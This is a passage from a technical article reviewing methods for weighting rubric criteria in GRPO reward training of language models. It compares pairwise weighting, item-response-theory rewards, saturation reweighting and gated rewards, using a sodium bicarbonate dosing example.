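Liu and colleagues could tune the balance between correctness and length by training with several weights, but a designer can't do that for a rubric with seven or more criteria that change with every prompt. Instead, someone has to judge how much each criterion matters. Judging is worthwhile only if training with the resulting weights produces a better model than training with equal weights.

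### How designers set the points

The language model that wrote the rubrics for Gunjal and colleagues gave each criterion both points and an importance label. One of their prompts is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but correcting the whole excess that quickly is risky, and the reference answer is about 150 mEq. The table shows the points the model assigned and the weights used in training for its labels.

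| Criterion | Label | Model's points | Training weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applies the correct formula | Essential | 5 | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 5 | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 4 | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation | Important | 3 | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 3 | 0.7 |
| Interprets the size of the acid excess | Optional | 2 | 0.3 |
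| Risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | −1 | 0.9 |

The two scales disagree most about the pitfall. Ignoring the sign, the model gave it a fifth as many points as an essential criterion, but the pitfall label carries nine tenths of the weight of the essential label. The pitfall's wording is also a problem. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls positively, so that a response earns the weight by avoiding the error. But this one begins "Does not mention the risks", so a judge that applied those words literally would reward a response for leaving the risks out.

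Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a test built on 5,000 medical conversations, and gave each criterion a positive or negative number of points. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) trains on these rubrics. Its reward is the points a response earns minus the points it loses for errors, all divided by the positive points available. GRPO standardizes rewards, so subtracting 5 points for an error has the same effect as adding 5 points for avoiding it.

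### Comparisons with equal weights

Gunjal and colleagues found no benefit from their importance labels. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. The model scored 37.2% with the labels and 38.8% without them, even though HealthBench scores answers using unequal points assigned by physicians. The difference could be due to chance, since the paper also reports 35.9% for what appears to be the same setup as the 37.2% result. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so the choice of criteria seems to have mattered more than their weights.

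The strongest results in favor of unequal weights come from Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*. They suspected that language models are bad at weighing a whole list of criteria at once, so they had a model compare two at a time and choose which should count more for the prompt, or neither. The model compared each pair twice, with the criteria in opposite orders, and they kept a preference only if both answers agreed.

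Each preference becomes a fixed ratio, α. With α = 2, the preferred criterion should have twice the weight of the other. Such ratios usually conflict. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, then A should have twice the weight of C by direct comparison but four times its weight by way of B. With aᵢⱼ for the ratio of criterion i to criterion j, the method finds weights that satisfy

aᵢ₁w₁ + aᵢ₂w₂ + … + aᵢₖwₖ = λwᵢ

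for every criterion, with the largest possible λ. In this example the weights are 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20. If all the ratios agreed, λ would equal the number of criteria, and it grows as they conflict more. It is 3.05 here, and would be 3.5 if C beat A, a circle of preferences that makes all three weights equal. When the conflict exceeds a threshold, the model compares every pair again with its earlier answers and reasons in view.

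Yang and colleagues tested the weights on six sets of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. They measured how often the better response got the higher weighted score. Every method used the same criteria and verdicts.

| Source of the weights | Average accuracy | Gain over equal weights, lowest to highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 73.0% | – |
| Numbers assigned directly by a model | 73.2% | −0.9 to 0.8 |
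| Importance labels, as in Gunjal and colleagues | 74.5% | 0.1 to 2.6 |
| Directly assigned numbers, averaged over repeated attempts | 74.5% | 0.5 to 3.6 |
| Lower weights for correlated criteria | 74.7% | 0.9 to 2.7 |
| Pairwise comparisons, no second round | 74.9% | −0.1 to 3.2 |
| Pairwise comparisons | 75.7% | 1.3 to 4.2 |

Pairwise comparisons did best on all six sets. Numerical weights that a model assigned in one attempt hardly helped. Coarse labels and averages of repeated attempts did better, which suggests that much of the problem with direct weights is noise.

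The fifth row of the table is harder to reconcile with the idea that importance is what counts. This method doesn't judge importance and only gives less weight to criteria that responses tend to pass or fail together, yet it recovered nearly two thirds of the gain. Yang and colleagues use a prompt about longer opening hours to show why this can work. Three overlapping criteria rewarded the same recommendation, so equal weights counted it three times. Their own method also corrects for overlap, because they instruct the model to treat a duplicate as less important than a specific, unique requirement. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the remaining gain comes from importance.

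Yang and colleagues also chose α and the threshold for a second round separately for each set. Their results are too favorable if they made those choices on the test pairs. The choice of α seems harmless, since every value they tried from 2 upward beat the correlation method on average across four sets. The threshold matters more, because without the second round the lead over the correlation method shrinks to about 0.2 points.

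They then used the weights to train three models with GRPO. The table gives the percentage of AlpacaEval answers that a judge preferred to a reference answer, adjusted for length.

| Model | Before training | Equal weights | Correlation-based | Averaged direct weights | Pairwise comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 16.7 | 19.1 | 20.4 | 22.7 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 30.1 | 33.8 | 36.5 | 36.2 | 37.7 |
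| Qwen3, 4B | 42.1 | 43.7 | 45.8 | 45.1 | 46.4 |

Pairwise weights beat equal weights on all five measures Yang and colleagues used, for all three models. Such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, although the measures overlap and the paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs. However, GPT-4.1 both set the weights and judged the trained models, so the weights may have trained the models to give answers that GPT-4.1 rates highly. This would also help explain why its averaged direct weights did so well for the smallest model. The earlier accuracy test is less exposed to this problem because its labels came from other sources, including human preferences and factual correctness.

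Comparing every pair also takes a lot of computation. Ten criteria require 90 queries per round, and GPT-4.1 processed between 40,000 and 186,000 input tokens per prompt on average, depending on the set. The weights depend only on the prompt and its rubric, so a designer computes them once per prompt, however many responses the model samples.

### Small effects of changing the ratios

Other experiments found smaller differences. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, trained each of three models with equal weights and with weights from GPT-4o. With the GPT-4o weights, the smallest model's average score over six benchmarks was 0.2 points lower than with equal weights, and the other two models' averages were 0.6 and 0.9 points higher.

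Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think-with-Rubrics*, trained a model to write its own rubric before answering. The rubrics distinguish hard rules, such as a required format, from general principles, such as being helpful. The model averaged 45.2% on two tests of instruction following when hard rules counted double and 44.6% when all criteria counted equally, a difference of about five prompts on one test and one prompt on the other. They conclude that the distinction captures some difference in importance but isn't a dominant influence on training.

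*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) applies weights to four groups of criteria for an agent, a model that acts by calling other software. The groups cover its choice of tools, the inputs it gives them, the safety of its final response and its helpfulness. Loye and colleagues compared weights that a model generated for each task with fixed weights for each type of task. With the fixed weights, safety scores were 0.1 to 3.0 points higher, and scores for useful tool use ranged from 1.0 point lower to 0.8 points higher. Dropping a group had larger effects. Without the criteria for a safe final response, the safety score fell by 12.0 points.

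The algebra of test scores predicts part of this. If the criteria have equal variance and are not negatively correlated, counting half of them double gives a total that correlates with the unweighted total at about 0.95 or more.

GRPO further reduces the effect of weights. A criterion is saturated when every sampled response gets the same verdict on it, and its weight then makes no difference. In data from Yazdani and colleagues, between 52% and 81% of criteria were saturated within a group of responses. On a rubric of ten criteria, that leaves roughly two to five that separate the responses. Weights can influence GRPO only when at least two criteria vary, because if only one does, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels its weight. They can change which of two responses ranks higher only when each does better than the other on at least one criterion.

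Errors by the judge may further weaken the effect of the weights. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted everything the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini, the judge that Gunjal and colleagues used, still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases where it had credited the original response. A newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, did so in 69.8%. A larger weight on an essential criterion can't teach the model to meet it if the judge gives credit whether or not the response does. If the judge's mistakes differ between responses, the larger weight magnifies them.

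### Estimating quality from the pattern of verdicts

Yazdani and colleagues drop the designer's points and treat a rubric as a test of the response. In their method, Rubric Response Theory, each response has an unknown quality z, and each criterion has a difficulty bⱼ and a discrimination aⱼ, as in item response theory. The probability that a response meets criterion j is

Pⱼ = Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The method starts from the assumption that quality follows a bell curve centered on zero. It then finds the value of z that best fits both this assumption and the full pattern of verdicts, and GRPO uses that value as the reward. A separate network predicts difficulty and discrimination from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and it keeps learning from new verdicts during training.

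Suppose a rubric has an easy, a medium and a hard criterion, with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. Each has a discrimination of 1, and quality has a standard deviation of 1.

| Criteria met | Total with one point each | Estimated quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy only | 1 | −0.34 |
| Hard only | 1 | −0.25 |
| Medium and hard | 2 | 0.25 |
| Easy and medium | 2 | 0.34 |

The hard criterion must be worth more points than the easy one to reproduce the order of the first two rows, but the easy criterion must be worth more to reproduce the order of the last two, so no fixed set of points can reproduce both. Meeting the hard criterion is strong evidence of quality for a weak response because it is surprising, while failing the easy criterion is strong evidence against quality for a strong response.

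Yazdani and colleagues prove that no fixed set of points for the criteria is best at every level of quality. As on a test, the best weight for a criterion is the slope of its log-odds, and under the normal curve that slope changes with z. In the example, the best weight for the hard criterion is 1.5 times the easy criterion's weight when quality is −1, and two thirds of the easy criterion's weight when quality is 1.

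With a 4-billion-parameter model and four sets of prompts, responses met 75.1% of criteria after training with this method and 73.4% after training on the designer's points. They also earned 75.5% of the designer's points, compared with 73.8%, even though the method does not use those points. But each condition had a single training run, and with two other models the differences in criteria met were −0.2 and 0.1 percentage points. A gain of 1.7 percentage points for one model in three is weak evidence that the method works in general.

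There is also little sign that unequal discriminations contributed. Yazdani and colleagues hid one verdict at a time, predicted it from the others, and measured how often a met criterion received a higher predicted probability than a failed one. The figure was 79.5% with fitted discriminations and 79.4% with equal ones, and equal discriminations did better on one of the four sets. Predicting from the average of the other verdicts gave 69.3%, so most of the improvement came from knowing how hard each criterion is. No training run isolated the effect of discrimination, because the runs with equal discriminations also estimated difficulty differently.

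The method assumes that better responses are more likely to meet each criterion and that a single quality connects all the criteria. A rubric that rewards both caution and directness may break this assumption.

### Moving weight away from saturated criteria

If many criteria no longer separate the responses, a designer could shift weight toward those that still do. Yazdani and colleagues compared their method with two that do this, POW3R and DIVA. POW3R starts from human weights and rescales them by how much the current responses differ on each criterion. DIVA weights each criterion by the variance of its scores.

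A fixed weight already has this effect to some degree. If two criteria have equal weights and pass rates of 50% and 10%, their standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.3, so the first contributes 1.7 times as much spread to the total. Weights proportional to the variances, 0.25 and 0.09, would raise that ratio to 4.6. A difficult requirement the model has only begun to meet would then count for less. In the same experiment, the 4-billion-parameter model earned 74.7% of the available points with POW3R, 73.8% with fixed points, and 73.1% with DIVA.

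Huang and colleagues' Focal Reward favors criteria with room for improvement instead. It first ranks the responses with the original weights. For each criterion it then averages the scores, counting the better responses more heavily, and divides by the maximum score to get a saturation Pₖ between 0 and 1. Apart from a small constant and a rescaling that keeps the total weight the same, the new weight is

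original weight × (1 − Pₖ)².

Focal Reward changes the weights of three equally weighted criteria with saturations of 10%, 50% and 90% to the ratio 81:25:1. With pass rates of 10%, 50% and 90%, variance weights would have the ratio 1:2.8:1. A criterion that the model usually fails therefore gets the largest weight under Focal Reward but one of the smallest under variance weighting.

Focal Reward raised the average over six benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.5 points compared with the better of equal weights and GPT-4o's weights. On the training criteria, the pass rate for those that were hardest for the original model was 5 to 10 points higher than with fixed weights, while the rate for the easiest differed by less than a point. The improvement depended on continually updating the weights. When Huang and colleagues froze them at their first values, one model averaged 46.0 on the four general benchmarks,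 about the same as with equal weights, compared with 48.6 with continual updates.

These results suggest that reweighting can help a designer who wants every criterion met and has set the weights only as a rough guide. But it also overrides much of the original weighting. The 20% of criteria that the model already satisfied best held about 30% of the total weight under GPT-4o's weights and about 6% after reweighting. Huang and colleagues found that equal weights and GPT-4o's weights became similar after reweighting, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and they take this as a sign of robustness. But cosine similarity can be high even when positive weights differ substantially. For example, weights that alternate between 2 and 1 have a similarity of 0.95 to equal weights.

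If Pₖ is treated as a pass rate, weighting by (1 − Pₖ)² amounts to minimizing the cube of each failure rate. Cutting failures from 50% to 40% then counts 61 times as much as cutting them from 10% to zero. This may suit a criterion about style, but not one about a dangerous dose.

Fan and Yoon's MetaRubric limits how far the weights can move. Each criterion belongs to one of four levels: nice to have, should have, must have, or contraindication, an error that the response must avoid. The weight is

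w = base weight of the level × exp(τ),

where τ is an adjustment that similar criteria share. After each stage of training, τ rises for groups that the model fails more often than average and falls for the others. A limit on τ and a rule about order keep the levels from changing places. If each level started with twice the weight of the one below, no weight could more than double or halve.

This preserves more of the designer's priorities than Focal Reward does, but the final weights still reflect the state of training as well as importance. On the hard part of HealthBench, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 13.0% with the full method and 10.6% with ordinary GRPO. When Fan and Yoon retrained the original model using the final rubric from the start, it scored 9.0%, barely above its 8.8% before training. The final rubric included rewritten criteria as well as new weights, and each setup had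 one training run, so the lower score can't be attributed to the weights alone.

### Why a weighted sum cannot express a requirement

Suppose one response to the sodium bicarbonate question recommends a dangerous 500 mEq but meets every other criterion in the table, including a warning about overcorrection. A second response applies the formula and recommends the safe 150 mEq but meets none of the other criteria. With equal weights, the dangerous response scores 6/7, or 86%, and the safe one scores 2/7, or 29%. With Gunjal and colleagues' weights, the dangerous response scores 4.3/5.3, or 81%, and the safe one scores 2.0/5.3, or 38%. The higher weight for "Essential" criteria narrows the gap, but training would still favor the dangerous response.

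Both responses apply the formula, so the safe one can win only if the dose criterion weighs more than the five remaining criteria combined, which total 3.3. Every criterion added to the rubric raises this threshold. With Gunjal and colleagues' weights, four optional criteria are enough to outweigh any essential one. MetaRubric's ordering rule keeps a single nice-to-have criterion from outweighing a comparable must-have criterion, but several together still can.

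A designer could give the dose a weight of 4 or 10. Such a large weight is more practical under GRPO than it looks. When the responses to a prompt differ on the dose, the dose dominates their advantages. When they all recommend a safe dose, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the differences on the minor criteria, so the model keeps learning them. This comes close to ranking the dose strictly above the other criteria. But if every sampled response recommends a dangerous dose, GRPO still reinforces the one with the best explanation.

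### Gates and minimum scores

A gate withholds the reward, or imposes a penalty, when a response fails a required criterion, however well it does on the rest. It corresponds to a conjunctive standard on an exam. A minimum score goes further by setting the reward to the lowest score on any criterion, so improving any other criterion does not raise it.

Huang and colleagues found that models trained with a gate on hard rules scored on average 3.3 to 4.3 points lower than models trained with equal weights, and models trained on minimum scores scored 2.9 to 4.2 points lower. The gate reduced the largest model's AlpacaEval score from 63.4% before training to 57.5%. However, these benchmarks mostly measure general quality, while a gate is meant to prevent particular failures. Huang and colleagues don't report how often the trained models broke the hard rules.

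One reason for the lower scores may be that strict rules give a model less to learn from. Suppose a response gets a reward of zero unless it recommends a safe dose, and the model recommends one in 5% of its responses. In 66% of its groups of eight responses, every response then gets zero, and the model learns nothing from those groups, not even how to explain the calculation. Requiring every criterion is harsher. A model with an independent 70% chance of meeting each of seven criteria meets all of them in 8% of its responses, and half of its groups of eight contain no response that meets them all.

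An examiner who requires a pass on every part doesn't face this problem, because the rule only decides who passes and the candidates learn elsewhere. Marking errors are a problem in both uses. If an examiner wrongly fails competent candidates at 5% of stations, about half of those candidates will fail at least one of 13 stations. A judge that makes the same mistake on 5% of criteria would reject 30% of perfect responses on a seven-criterion rubric. With a weighted sum, a response loses only that criterion's points for each such mistake.

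Gates are therefore safest for a few requirements that software can check reliably. In RUBAS, programs perform every check except whether the agent refused a request. If the agent breaks a strict rule, such as a required order of actions, the whole group of criteria gets a penalty score, but that group is only one of four in a weighted average. If the four groups had equal weight and the penalty were −1, the lowest ordinary score, an agent with perfect scores in the other three groups would still earn 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. A gate can make a rule binding on the whole response only if it is applied after the group scores are combined.

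A minimum can also be used within a single criterion. MetaRubric's judge gives three scores: whether the response satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required information or action, and whether the evidence supports it. The criterion earns the lowest of the three. All three are conditions for the same credit, so a good score on one should not make up for a failure on another. MetaRubric also caps the whole reward when the response makes unsupported claims. Removing these checks lowered the score by 1.2 points on the hard part of HealthBench and 2.6 points on a test of dental X-rays.
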